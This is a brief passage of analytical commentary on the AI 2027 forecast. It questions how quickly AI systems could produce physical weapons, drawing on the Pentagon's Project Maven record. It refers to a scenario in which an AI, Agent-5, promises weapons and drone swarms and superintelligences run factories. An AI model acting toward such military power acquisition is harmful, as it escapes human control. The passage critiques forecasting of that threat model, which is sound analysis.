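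Physical weapons could take even longer. In the scenario, Agent-5 promises new ones within a few months, and there are swarms of insect-sized drones by 2029. Maven spread through accounts on existing computers, so its doubling time can't be used to estimate how fast factories could produce weapons. The closest evidence, the troubled attempt to put Maven's models on drones, is discouraging. *AI 2027* argues that superintelligences would run the factories and that governments would waive the red tape. On that argument, the forecast depends on how capable the AI is, and hardly at all on the Pentagon's record since 2017.
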